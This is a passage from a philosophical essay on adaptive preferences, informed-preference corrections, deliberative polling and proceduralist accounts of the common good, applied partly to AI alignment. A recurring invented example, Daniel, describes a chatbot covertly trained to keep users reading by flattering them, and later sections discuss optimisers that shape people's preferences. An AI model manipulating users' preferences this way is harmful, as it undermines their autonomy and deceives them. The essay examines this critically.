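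If Baber is right, a preference theory already condemns the deprivation, because it leaves people with options they themselves rank low. But she says in a note that by "preference" she means informed preference, what a person would choose after due deliberation with all the relevant information. So even this defence does not take people's votes and survey answers at face value. In the village, the women vote for the road even though they could choose a school. Baber would have to say that they don't know enough about schooling, or don't believe anyone will build the school. The second is quite plausible, since people who have watched schemes fail have good reason to doubt the next one.

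### Adapted preferences that make sense

The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends preferences that really have adapted, whether people formed them to fit their options or later revised them to fit. Most people's tastes in food and choices of career depend on what was around them, and nobody thinks they should ignore these preferences when deciding what to do. Bruckner therefore presumes that an adaptive preference gives a person a reason to act on it, as other preferences do, unless something shows otherwise.

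On his account, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she never reflects on it. Suppose a pianist injures her hand, takes up teaching and comes to prefer it. If she thought about how her preference changed, she would probably be glad of the change. Another injured pianist, who now says that concerts are vulgar, might be embarrassed to notice that he started saying so only after his injury.

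Endorsement in this sense is a considered judgement about a preference, so wanting to have the preference is not enough. Friedman's obedient wife wanted to be rid of her disobedient wants, and Bruckner would treat that as one more preference, with no special authority over the others. He admits he hasn't settled how much reflection endorsement takes. Some people would endorse obviously inconsistent preferences after a little thought, but he thinks requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. The test also has trouble with lifelong deprivation, because a woman whose standards have adapted along with her wants will endorse the wants by those standards.

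Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. To see why one might think so, suppose two women both prefer to have no say in village affairs. One gave up hope of having a say, while the other always had one and finds meetings dull. If having no say is bad for people, it is bad for both women, so adaptation does not explain why it is bad. If the problem is instead that the first woman's husband frightened her out of speaking, that fear would be a problem even if her options had never been limited.

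This argument is a stronger objection to anyone who wants to discount a preference because of its history alone than to Nussbaum. She already thinks that no rule about how preferences arise can identify the bad ones, which is why she wrote a list.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) offers a reply on behalf of such people. Suppose a driver with a long commute cares more about fuel economy than about an elegant interior, but cannot buy the efficient car. She now has a reason to buy the more elegant one, but no reason to decide that fuel economy matters less, because her commute is as long as before. Someone who changes her view of how good an option is merely because it is out of reach has made a mistake in reasoning, and in such cases the adaptation itself is the fault. This seems right about the fox, but it doesn't obviously apply to a woman who has had too little schooling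 all her life, since she may never have valued schooling more than she does now.

### The case against overruling people

Many defenders of preferences care less about the theory of rationality than about what happens once officials are allowed to override what people want. Under Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, the ultimate test of what is good for an individual can only be that individual's own wants. Anyone who rejects this principle has to say whose judgement should replace the individual's. In practice, the people who get overruled are usually those with the least power to object.

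Begon, a political philosopher at Durham University, describes the worry that treating strongly held preferences as unreliable calls people's rationality into question and further excludes groups who are already marginalised. For example, many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they would not choose to be non-disabled. An outsider who assumes that disability is a misfortune can dismiss this as adaptation, and then nothing a disabled person says could count against the assumption.

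Discounting preferences can also create a practical problem. An official who has decided that the village women's votes reflect deprivation has little reason to ask them about the school, and may never learn, for instance, that the teacher beats pupils.

Begon thinks that critics of adaptive preferences and their opponents are partly arguing about different things. A preference can be a poor guide to a person's well-being or a poor guide to what justice requires, and in *Disability, rationality, and justice* Begon treats only the first kind as irrational. A wheelchair user may be content never to enter the town hall. She may be right that her life goes well without it, and the town may still owe her a ramp. We can set aside her contentment when deciding about the ramp without calling her irrational. This avoids insulting people, but it introduces a standard of justice that does not come from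 their preferences.

The argument against paternalism applies most strongly to forcing people to live in a certain way. Nussbaum's list requires only that people have certain opportunities, which they may decline. But the village can afford only one project. If it builds the school on the grounds that the women's present wants don't count, it overrules their preference for the road, even if nobody has to attend classes.

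### Correcting for facts and logic

The second line of defence gives up some of this protection in return for a better answer to the objection from adaptation. Two invented people will help compare the corrections. Meena is forty, and until recently nobody had offered her schooling. Her village now has a free evening class, but she would rather not go. Daniel used to love long novels. For a year he has used a chatbot that writes stories to order. Its developer trained it to keep users reading, without telling them, and Daniel reads longest when a character like him turns out to have been right all along. He now prefers the chatbot's stories to novels.

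Harsanyi proposed replacing what he called manifest preferences, which show in a person's behaviour, with true preferences, which the person would have with full information, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. He also excluded some preferences from the social sum, such as those that come from malice, envy or sadism. He did this on moral grounds rather than to correct errors about what people want, since someone could be well informed and still want to hurt others.

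His correction works well for Meena if she thinks that the class costs money or that people of her age can't learn to read. If she is afraid of what her husband will do, the condition about her state of mind may deal with that. If she has simply never come to care about reading, it is much less clear what the correction would change. Daniel's case is harder because he already knows what the stories are like, so he has no false beliefs about their content to correct. We could tell him how the developer trained the chatbot, but he might go on reading anyway.

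In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt was more specific about how facts should affect wants. He considered a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, without influence from prestige, rewards, punishments or evaluative language. Brandt drew on the psychology of conditioning. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him in childhood may know that most dogs are harmless, but the fear may fade only if he brings this to mind many times when it matters. Brandt also thought that early deprivation could produce exaggerated desires, as when someone who grew up poor cannot stop hoarding money, whereas Sen's contented poor want too little.

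Brandt's procedure could do more for Meena than a leaflet would. She might picture herself reading a letter from her daughter or the label on a medicine, and after a while come to want to be able to read. She might also feel nothing. Daniel could dwell on how each story flatters him until the pleasure wore off, though many pleasures survive this treatment. Brandt accepted that whatever desires survive are rational for that person, and that two people with the same facts may end up wanting different things.

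Brandt also saw that people's desires change over time, and that full information doesn't remove this difficulty. A boy of six may want to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster, and nobody thinks his parents should plan for it. Brandt therefore doubted that the idea of satisfying a person's desires as much as possible over a whole life even made sense, and thought that a benevolent person should aim at happiness instead. In Daniel's case, someone has to decide whether to correct the preferences he has now or those he had a year ago, and the results may differ.

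### Correcting for covert influence

A correction can also look at how a person came to hold a preference, as Colburn's test for covert influence does. He understands autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. This requires that the person would endorse her values if she reflected on them, and that her reflection is free from influences that would stop the decision from being her own.

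Colburn counts an explanation as "covert" only if it would stop being the explanation once the person knew about it, so going unnoticed is not enough. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. The preference they come out with depends on their not knowing about the frames. If they find out, they may still want ice cream, but then they have either found other reasons for wanting it or have a craving they would rather be without.

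Colburn's test can detect a fault in Daniel's new taste that Harsanyi's might miss. Suppose Daniel says he likes the stories because they are well made, when he really likes them because they tell him he was right. If he could not keep the preference in its present form after accepting that explanation, the influence was covert. If he knows that the stories flatter him and enjoys being flattered, the influence was not covert. The developer's secrecy does not by itself make the influence covert, since Daniel's taste might have developed the same way if he had known about the training.

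In Meena's case, the test often detects no covert influence. She may say openly that she has no interest in school because school was never for people like her, and still have no interest in it. Colburn offers the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition of independence, so he can consistently say that her independence has suffered in some other way, but he would need a further account to explain how.

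Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. Some cases support this reply. A shy student, for instance, may come to love the theatre because a teacher's praise flattered her, and she might be unable to accept that as her reason. Few people would want to discount her love of the theatre. Colburn could answer that her autonomy suffered a little and her life improved a lot. That answer is sensible, but it means we can't leave a preference out when measuring people's good just because it was formed covertly.

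### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed a more ambitious correction in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. He starts with a simple case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but he would choose box B if he knew the facts, so a helpful machine would give him box B.

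Yudkowsky then extends the idea from one missing fact to whole characters and societies. The AI would estimate what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act only where these estimates agree. He calls the target coherent extrapolated volition.

The AI would also have to track how reliable its estimates are. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes are hard to predict, "muddle" for cases where they contradict each other, and "distance" for cases where they are so far from her present wishes that she would have trouble understanding them. He wanted the AI to need more agreement to do something than to refrain from it. In Harsanyi's sum, by contrast, a large enough gain to some people outweighs any amount of disagreement. Yudkowsky's proposal also need not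 fix a permanent goal, since people's extrapolated wish might be for a different arrangement.

The clause about growing up together lets this proposal address Meena's case in a way that Harsanyi and Brandt cannot. They give the facts to Meena as she is. Yudkowsky's AI would also consider how she might have developed among people who read and expected her to read. Her interest in the class might be one of the first things to change. The clause about the people they wished they were helps her less if her ideals have adapted too.

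For Daniel, the result depends heavily on where the extrapolation begins. If he still wishes he were someone who could finish a long novel, the AI can start from that wish. If the year with the chatbot has removed the wish too, the AI would need another reason to use his earlier preferences. Daniel also couldn't easily check the result, because it would be a prediction about a person who doesn't exist. A system that optimises any one privileged set of preferences, even a corrected one, can still have an incentive to influence people in ways they would reject.

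### Which changes should count

Yudkowsky assumes that some changes of mind are improvements that an AI should follow. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for such changes in real data. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including how many dependent children they had, the years of life they would gain and their past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

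On average, people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed more often when the choice was hard, and those who took longer to answer were somewhat less consistent, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the changes. Many participants also came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues give two explanations. Participants may have grown tired and simplified the task, in which case an AI should follow their earlier answers. Or practice may have helped them work out what they thought mattered, in which case it should follow the later ones. The choices alone do not show which explanation is right.

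This difference affects systems that learn from such answers. The researchers trained separate models on each participant's choices. The models based on the usual method for fitting human comparisons had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Collecting more choices might not help, because the researchers would still not know why people's choices changed.

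The study did not involve deprivation or an AI that influences people, and two weeks is a short time. Still, it clearly illustrates a problem that any correction has to face. A log of Daniel's reading would show his move from novels to flattering stories, but it would look much the same if he had discovered a kind of writing he had good reason to prefer.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems and the institutions around them work with "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about and why. A ranking can record that someone puts honesty above tact, but a thick model would also record that she values honesty because it lets people trust each other. A system could then distinguish this value from a passing mood or social pressure.

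One proposed method uses a language model to interview people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants describe what they would pay attention to in choosing what to say, for example whether the words are kind or supportive. Asking them to rank replies would mostly divide them into two camps, and asking them to state their values would produce slogans. A criterion counts as a value only if the person does not treat it as a mere means to something else.

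Edelman and colleagues also suggest ways to recognise when a change of values is an improvement. A new value may fix an error or omission in an old one, or reconcile two that conflict. For example, respect for the other person might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

The interview might bring out something that Meena's ranking doesn't show. If asked what matters to her when she deals with officials and shopkeepers, she might say that she hates being cheated. Reading would help with that, so her own values give her a reason to attend the class. Daniel might say that he reads to meet people unlike himself, and then notice that the chatbot's stories never include any. But he might instead say that he reads for comfort, which the stories give him.

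The method helps least when the value itself is missing. Having a chatbot conduct the interview also carries a risk. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long dialogue it is hard to separate what a user would have reported unprompted from what the system suggested and the user accepted. They raise this against methods that store values as plain text, but it seems to apply to their own interviews too. They also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

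### When an informed person still says no

Suppose Meena tries the class for a month. She learns what reading would do for her, pictures it vividly, has nothing to fear from her husband, and still prefers her evenings as they were. Harsanyi's and Brandt's corrections leave her original preference unchanged. If deprivation caused that preference, the defence seems to fail in the kind of case Sen had in mind.

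One reply is to accept the result. Baber allows that some women might prefer to live by a code that subordinates them even with all the relevant information, and her theory implies that they are better off getting what they prefer. This is less alarming if such people are rare. It is hard to find anyone who fully understands malnutrition and prefers it. People who understand a reading class and decline it are easier to find, but they are less obviously making a mistake. So the preferences that people would keep if fully informed may mostly be ones we would hesitate to overrule anyway. This is a reasonable guess, and the defence depends heavily on it.

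Another reply comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggested that a person's good consists in what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. At forty, Meena may have little use for the class. The informed Meena could still want her seven-year-old self to have gone to school, and judge that a life with schooling would have suited her better. That would explain what she lost through deprivation without denying that her present preference is reasonable. The account would not explain this loss if the informed Meena also endorsed her childhood as it was.

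A defender could also use Begon's distinction and say that Meena's life goes well but her society wronged her. Many people will find this the most natural description. But if the common good includes giving people what justice requires, and their corrected preferences don't determine what that is, then adding up those preferences cannot define the common good.

### Different routes to different answers

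All these corrections seem to assume there is something definite Meena would want. The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned this in the 1990s. Sobel pointed out that to be fully informed about the lives open to her, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, and that some experiences exclude others. Someone who has sampled a hundred ways of living can't also know what it is like to live as an Amish person who has never considered an alternative. Rosati argued that what people take in depends on their personalities. A person who could fully appreciate every possible life might be so different from Meena that it is unclear why that person's preferences should settle what is good for Meena.

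The order of experiences could also matter. If Meena visits a lively city college first, the village class may seem dreary. If she starts with the class and does well, she may want the college next.

Such differences could change the result for the village. The school wins the count only if each woman prefers it to the road by more than 3 points. Suppose one reasonable course of reflection would lead the women to prefer it by 8 points each, and another by 2. They would prefer the school either way, but it would win the first count and lose the second. For a rule that adds up strengths of preference, the different courses of reflection must therefore produce the same strengths, not just the same ranking of the options.

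Yudkowsky's answer is to act only where the extrapolations converge. This avoids false precision, but it may leave the AI with little to do, which would suit those who like things as they are. A less demanding answer is to accept a range of corrected preferences and draw only the conclusions that hold across the range. In the village, we could say that the women's vote for the road does not represent what they would want on reflection, and that reflection alone doesn't decide between the projects. Harsanyi wanted much more than that from a social ranking, but it is enough to rule out citing the vote as proof that the road is best.

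### Values inside the correction

Nussbaum objected that we can't tell a video that corrects women's preferences from one that distorts them without relying on values such as self-respect. Edelman and colleagues similarly object that preference models in general require someone to decide what counts as full information, or which conditions make a choice unreliable. They add that one could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons, so even choosing the questions requires some idea of what is worth caring about.

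A defender can answer that standards for reasoning are different from ideals of how to live. A false belief is a fault whether it concerns schools or train times. Brandt's procedure fits this answer best, because he deliberately kept evaluative language out of it, but it is also one of the corrections most likely to leave Meena indifferent. Yudkowsky goes further and imagines that people had grown up together, so he has to say what sort of growing up would be an improvement. In general, the corrections that undo more of the effects of deprivation seem to rely on more contestable values.

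Yudkowsky tried to avoid imposing such values by letting people's own wishes guide how the AI extrapolates those wishes. This is attractive for someone like Daniel, who may have clear views about which influences he would disown. It works less well for people whose standards have also adapted, since they may choose a correction that leaves the adaptation in place.

Edelman and colleagues accept that their own approach takes a stance on what can count as a value. They compare it to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. The comparison is a little generous, because in one version they describe, the interviewer leaves out "acquiring wealth" as only a means to other things. Someone who sincerely regards a fortune as part of a life well lived might disagree, and their complaint would be about what the method lets them say as well as how they can say it.

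Even so, a correction that relies on a few values works differently from a list of goods. Suppose a nun knows what life outside the convent is like, has nothing to fear from leaving and chooses to stay. A defender of corrected preferences counts her choice in full, whatever anyone thinks of convents, because the values in the correction concern only the conditions under which she chose. An objectivist also has to ask whether the life she chose is good for her, although Nussbaum would let her choose it.

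Nobody can observe a corrected preference, so someone has to estimate what Meena would want, and an official who does so from a distance can misjudge her as badly as an official with a list. The obvious check is to give her the facts, let her try the class and ask her again. That works for a class she can leave after a month, but less well for the choice between the road and the school, because the village has to spend the money before the women can find out what having a school is like.

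## The proceduralist reply

An objectivist would choose between the village's road and school by consulting a list of goods, while a defender of corrected preferences would estimate what the women would want on reflection. Proceduralists object that somebody else could do either on the women's behalf. They hold that a goal becomes the village's common good, or at least one it may legitimately pursue, because the villagers settled on it together in a fair way.

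The words "or at least" matter because Blum can't say that a properly run political system got the common good wrong, while a more cautious proceduralist can. She thinks a fair decision gives the village the right to go ahead, and she leaves open whether it chose well. She avoids the original objection, which attacks a definition of the common good, because she doesn't offer one. But she still has to say whether a vote by women whose wants have shrunk gives the village that right.

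### Counting votes

The simplest fair process takes people's preferences as they are and counts them. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, sets out a procedural case for majority rule that rests on a theorem Kenneth May proved in 1952. When there are two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of votes.
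- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats both options alike.
- Extra votes never hurt an option, and an extra vote breaks a tie.

None of these conditions concerns how a voter came by her preference. Once the women's wants have adapted, the road wins by 100 votes to none, and majority rule still meets all of May's conditions. The theorem therefore shows that the count was fair to the voters, given their votes, but it doesn't help with the problem of adaptation.

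Two other arguments for majority rule are based on its results, and adaptation causes problems for both. Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, a large majority is almost certain to be right. By the same arithmetic, if deprivation has made each woman more likely than not to misjudge what a school would do for her, then the more women vote, the more likely the majority is to be wrong. The other argument is that majority rule satisfies the most people, and so produces the most utility if everyone has the same amount at stake. The women had much more at stake than the men before their wants adapted, but seem to have less afterwards.

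### Discussion that changes what people want

Deliberative democrats want people to reason together before they vote, and expect some of them to change their minds. In a much-quoted summary reported by List, Jon Elster, whose fox made adaptation famous, said that politics should treat preferences "with a view to changing them by public debate and confrontation". In a good discussion, preferences would change because of what people had said for and against the options, whereas the fox's changed because of what he could reach.

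The philosopher Joshua Cohen described the ideal in 1989. Participants are free and equal, and they have to support their proposals with reasons. I may think that wanting something is reason enough to propose it, but other people needn't see that as a reason to agree. I have to look for reasons they could accept, and if I can't find any, I may stop wanting it so much. For Cohen, the common good consists of the interests and ideals that survive this process.

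Cohen was stricter than Elster about the Stoic who trains himself to want only what he can get. He imagined a Stoic slave who deliberately cultivates the desire to be a good slave. The slave has thought about his desires, but he has never had alternatives or any say in how he lives, so Cohen denied that he acts autonomously. The remedy is to give people in his position a real say, which private reflection cannot provide.

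Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in an uncoerced discussion where only the better argument counts. He also thought that people interpret their own needs through the values of their culture, and that they can question those values in discussion. This fits the case of Jayamma, the brick worker, well. Even if she had no hidden desire for equal pay, she could have heard another worker ask why men earned more for lighter work, and noticed that nobody had a good answer.

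Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in a 1991 essay on politics and preferences that governments can't simply respect people's existing preferences, because existing laws and property rights have helped to shape them. He held that a democracy may depart from people's private choices in three situations. Citizens may, on reflection, have aspirations that they don't act on as consumers, as when people who mostly watch comedies support serious public broadcasting. Their wants may have adapted to unjust conditions. Or they may have a habit, such as smoking, in which each choice is attractive but the whole series is bad for them. Sunstein is a less pure proceduralist than Cohen, since he would let a legislature act against preferences that injustice has produced, which requires the legislature to identify them first.

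### Why accept adaptation and refuse the list?

Adaptation is a problem for a theory that adds up wants. Deliberative democrats, however, already assume that wants depend on circumstances, and this is one of their reasons for holding a discussion. They can agree with Nussbaum that the women's vote for the road is poor evidence of what a school would do for them, but they disagree with her about who may act on that.

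Nussbaum would use her list to discount the women's preference. A deliberative democrat would instead invite her to the village meeting, where she could describe what literate women elsewhere have done with their education, and the women could tell her that the last teacher beat the pupils. Her list could supply good arguments, but it would give her no authority to overrule the women if she failed to persuade them.

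The argument behind this position goes roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good, and evidence and argument don't bring them to agree.
2. A collective decision binds the people who disagree with it. Those who use collective power therefore owe a justification to everyone under it.
3. A disputed theory of the good can't provide this justification, even if it is true, because some people reasonably reject it.
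4. People who disagree about the good can still accept certain conditions of decision, such as an equal vote, a chance to be heard and a requirement to give reasons.
5. So a collective goal gets its legitimacy from the conditions under which people chose it.

Step 1 is more convincing when applied to taking part in politics than to being properly fed, so an objectivist with a short enough list could accept it and say that it does not affect her list.

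I expect an objectivist to resist step 3 by arguing that if a school really is good for girls, the village needs no further permission to build one. Proceduralists can answer that a stranger who forces a sick man to take medicine wrongs him even if the medicine works. This comparison is weaker for a school that nobody has to attend, though the women would still lose their road. A separate objection, that the conditions in step 4 already contain a theory of the good, threatens the whole argument.

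Steps 4 and 5 also need deliberation to achieve something when people still disagree. *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy* (Pettit 2024) explains how it could, using the example of people on a beach who form a human chain to reach a struggling swimmer. Some want the tallest person at the front, while others think experience or strength matters more. They disagree about how much height matters, but they all accept that it could matter. As a group keeps arguing, it accumulates considerations that its members accept as relevant and must use to justify policies to one another. Pettit thinks a society can acquire common standards for its government this way without reaching consensus.

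Bargaining can prevent this. Suppose the tall man wants the glory and refuses to help unless he gets the front place. He is no longer offering the others a reason, and they can only accept his terms or make demands of their own. In the village, the men might agree to dig for a road but not for a school. A woman who has learned to ask for little would do badly in such bargaining. She would do better if the villagers had already accepted that everyone's needs count, because someone else could then raise her needs for her, though perhaps no one would.

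### What happened in deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think if it had a good chance to discuss an issue. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) uses nine of these polls to test whether discussion gives people's preferences a more orderly pattern.

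The pattern matters because majority rule can fail when there are more than two options. Suppose one third of the villagers rank the road first, then the school, then a clinic. Another third rank the school first, then the clinic, then the road. The rest rank the clinic first, then the road, then the school. Two thirds of the village then prefer the road to the school, two thirds the school to the clinic, and two thirds the clinic to the road, so whichever one the village builds, a majority would have preferred another.

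This can't happen if the options can be placed on a line so that everyone's ranking is single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. For example, the options might be "no school", "small school" and "large school", in that order. Someone who most wants the large school but prefers no school to a small one does not have a single-peaked ranking on this line. If everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same line and the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option.

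Real groups seldom fit perfectly, so the researchers measured how close they came:

S = m / n

Here n is the number of people, and m is the largest number of people whose rankings all fit the same line. A score of 1 means everyone fits. If nobody is indifferent between options, the lowest possible score is 2/3 with three options and 1/3 with four.

In each poll, the organisers interviewed a random sample of the public and sent the participants balanced briefing papers. The participants then met for a weekend, where they talked in small groups with moderators who tried not to steer them, and questioned panels of experts and policy makers who disagreed with each other. At the end they answered the original questions again. The samples ranged from 132 to 343 people, and the polls covered thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the future of the British monarchy and property tax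 sharing between towns around New Haven.

On average, S rose by 0.101. It rose by 0.141 on the seven issues that had received little public attention, but barely changed on the three most prominent ones. The biggest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on tax sharing in New Haven, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. Half of the New Haven participants discussed taxes first and half discussed the local airport first. In each group, most or all of the rise on taxes came while people were discussing taxes, so the discussion probably caused it.

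Participants might have copied the rankings of politicians they trusted. To check this, List and colleagues took the ten issues for which they had suitable questions and compared people who knew more about the issue at the end with people who knew less. S rose by 0.147 in the better-informed group and by 0.052 in the other. This suggests that learning contributed to the rise, though people who learn more in a weekend may differ in other ways too.

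The participants didn't generally come to agree. An index of agreement on first choices rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. Still, many people changed their minds. On eight issues, the option that could beat each of the others in a majority vote changed over the weekend. List concludes in the later review that deliberation changes opinions but can't replace voting, because it doesn't normally produce unanimity.

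S is the wrong measure for adapted wants. Suppose that every man in the village prefers no school to a small one and a small one to a large one, while every woman has the opposite ranking. All 100 rankings fit the line, so S is 1. If the women's wants then adapt until they rank the options as the men do, S is still 1. It would also stay at 1 if a discussion revived their interest in a school. A rise in S means that more people have come to see an issue along the same line, but they may all be hoping for too little.

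The researchers also sorted participants by knowledge rather than deprivation, and didn't test whether people who had gone without something came to ask for more of it. The polls do support the deliberative reply's assumption that ordinary people can learn about an unfamiliar issue and revise their preferences in a weekend, but they don't show that a weekend undoes the effects of lifelong deprivation.

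One of the Texas polls should make an objectivist uneasy. An electricity company called WTU asked 230 people to rank five goals. The numbers of first choices were:

| Goal | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise cost | 59 | 46 |
| Maintain environmental quality | 24 | 36 |
| Ensure adequate supply now and later | 34 | 76 |
| Meet everyone's basic electricity needs | 93 | 60 |
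| Minimise outages | 11 | 11 |

Meeting everyone's basic needs began as the clear favourite and ended in second place. Perhaps people had learned that nobody's basic needs are secure without an adequate supply, in which case poor households may have lost nothing. Or perhaps participants who could easily pay their bills became preoccupied with the planning problem. The counts fit both explanations. Proceduralists can't promise that a fair discussion will move people towards the goods on Nussbaum's list, and they must accept the result when it doesn't.

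### Does deliberation need a vanguard?

Some democrats dislike the idea that discussion should transform people. *The ideology behind the notion of the deliberative transformation*, a June 2026 post on a blog about choosing decision makers by lottery, argues that this idea is elitist. Democracy assumes that citizens are the most reliable judges of their own values and interests. If their views become valid only after a suitable discussion, their current views are invalid, and somebody has to lead them to better ones. The post compares such a leader to a vanguard, an enlightened group that rules until the masses meet its standards.

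The blogger objects to the claim that people commonly hold strong views they would reject after deliberating. That claim is close to the theory of adaptation's account of the village women, so the charge applies especially strongly here. The blogger has no objection to people thinking before they vote, or filling gaps in their knowledge that they were already aware of.

In the comments, a reader, Pierre-Etienne, replied that deliberative democrats need only believe that some people are sometimes mistaken. On this view, everyone still makes up their own mind, and a procedure that lets people correct themselves is better than one that doesn't. The blogger answered that if mistakes are uncommon, changes of mind will be too rare to matter much, and only an elitist would put them at the centre of a theory.

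The polls give some evidence that large changes of mind sometimes happen on prominent issues. Many of the changes on electricity policy could be people forming a first opinion, as the blogger accepts. But Australia's head of state was a prominent issue, since the country was about to hold a referendum on it. Before the weekend, 170 participants put a directly elected president first and 69 put a president appointed by parliament first. Afterwards the numbers were 67 and 209. On the other two prominent issues, the winning option stayed the same.

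Despite these figures, the worry about who is in charge remains. Another commenter, Max, helped moderate a two-day discussion among 26 people in Los Angeles. The organisers mixed advocacy with moderation, but Max thought participants treated the organisers' opinions much like anyone else's. The more serious problem came later, when the draft report left out one of the three parts of the group's recommendation and the moderators needed a photograph of the whiteboard to settle the matter.

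I think Pierre-Etienne has the stronger argument, provided that the women's votes count in full before and after the discussion. This differs from discounting their present preferences. But an organiser who was sure that the women needed a school could keep arranging discussions until they voted for one, and then stop. To prevent this, the villagers would have to agree beforehand how long to talk and when to vote.

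### Legitimacy and a very capable optimiser

Some AI researchers have made a similar argument about systems that predict what people want. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticise unilateral optimisation, in which a system pursues its objective while treating people as part of a fixed environment. They give several reasons to think that such a system would predict badly once people started reacting to it. They then argue that even if it could predict every reaction perfectly, it would still lack legitimacy.

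In an open society, people affected by an important decision can offer information that only they have, ask for reasons and contest the outcome. An optimiser that goes straight to its answer bypasses this process, even when the answer is right. Its objective also settles disagreements about values that a democracy deliberately leaves open. And satisfying preferences that the system helped to form "shapes people rather than serving them".

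This last point connects the proceduralist argument to AI-shaped preferences. Daniel came to prefer flattering chatbot stories to novels. The chatbot might have predicted his new taste perfectly, but that wouldn't show that he had any say in acquiring it. Trivedi and colleagues treat legitimacy as a limit on which solutions are admissible, so efficiency can't make an illegitimate system admissible. This seems too strict for some emergencies. If an unaccountable system sent ambulances to the right places and saved many lives, most people would want to keep it running while they fixed its accountability.

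Legitimacy also doesn't require everyone to take part in every decision. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) points out that people accept many decisions by unelected public health officials and car designers. It argues that they do so because democratic institutions oversee these decisions indirectly, and because the people who make them can justify them well enough for others to challenge them. The paper recommends holding AI systems to account in a similar way and puts less emphasis on involving the public in training them.

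A right to challenge a decision rarely helps a person who asks for little. Meena, the forty-year-old who would rather not go to a free evening class, would see nothing to complain about if an AI system that recommends courses never mentioned one to her. Overseers might help her more if they check which groups never hear about courses instead of waiting for complaints.

### Gabriel's fair principles

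In 2020, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, published the best-known statement of the proceduralist view of AI. He considered whether an AI system should align with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. He rejected revealed preferences partly because people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Citing Sen, he warned that a system might act on data that reflected entrenched discrimination.

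Gabriel also thought that most people agree on the core of human well-being, including health, shelter and education. But he didn't think developers could simply promote these goods, because interests don't settle how to weigh one person's claims against another's, and because imposing even a true moral theory on people who reasonably rejected it would be domination. He saw the task as finding principles that people with different moral beliefs could regard as fair. He suggested three ways to look for them, which would have quite different consequences for Meena.

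One approach is to look for principles that people already support for different reasons, such as human rights. This helps Meena, because a right to education doesn't depend on her asking for it. But Gabriel admits that rights against interference have much wider support than rights to goods and services. The rights that would help Meena most are therefore less likely to have everyone's support already.

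Another is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be, so each has to consider that she might be Meena. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of this procedure with 2,508 participants. People behind the veil were more likely than those who knew their own position to choose principles for AI that gave priority to the worst-off, and more likely to endorse their choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than political views or attitudes to risk. Giving priority to the worst-off protects Meena if how people are doing is measured by schooling or income, but she may not be among the worst-off if it is measured by contentment.

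The remaining way is to vote on principles after public discussion. Meena's vote then counts the same as everyone else's, and her low expectations shape it. The discussion might raise those expectations, and other people might argue on her behalf.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) develops this last idea for assistants that affect both their users and other people. It proposes that principles should come from fair social deliberation and that people should actively endorse them, and it looks ahead to fairer, more participatory processes. Gabriel has also argued that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to an AI system, they require a fair process and also require the system to support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. Compared with a procedure alone, a requirement about outcomes would better protect someone who asks for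 little, but it moves Gabriel some way back towards the objectivists.

### Claims and requests

Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle* (2025), describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that two common goals for AI systems, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give incomplete guidance when a system affects many parties in many settings. For example, a chatbot can help a landlord in ways that harm a tenant, and the second goal provides no way to decide between them. Gabriel and Keeling also think both goals have the wrong kind of justification, because they ignore the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They propose that AI systems follow principles that result from fair processes.

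The meaning of "claim" could make a large difference to Meena. If a claim is something a person asserts, she has few, because she asserts very little. But a claim can also be something that others owe her whether or not she mentions it, just as a child can have a claim to food before she can talk.

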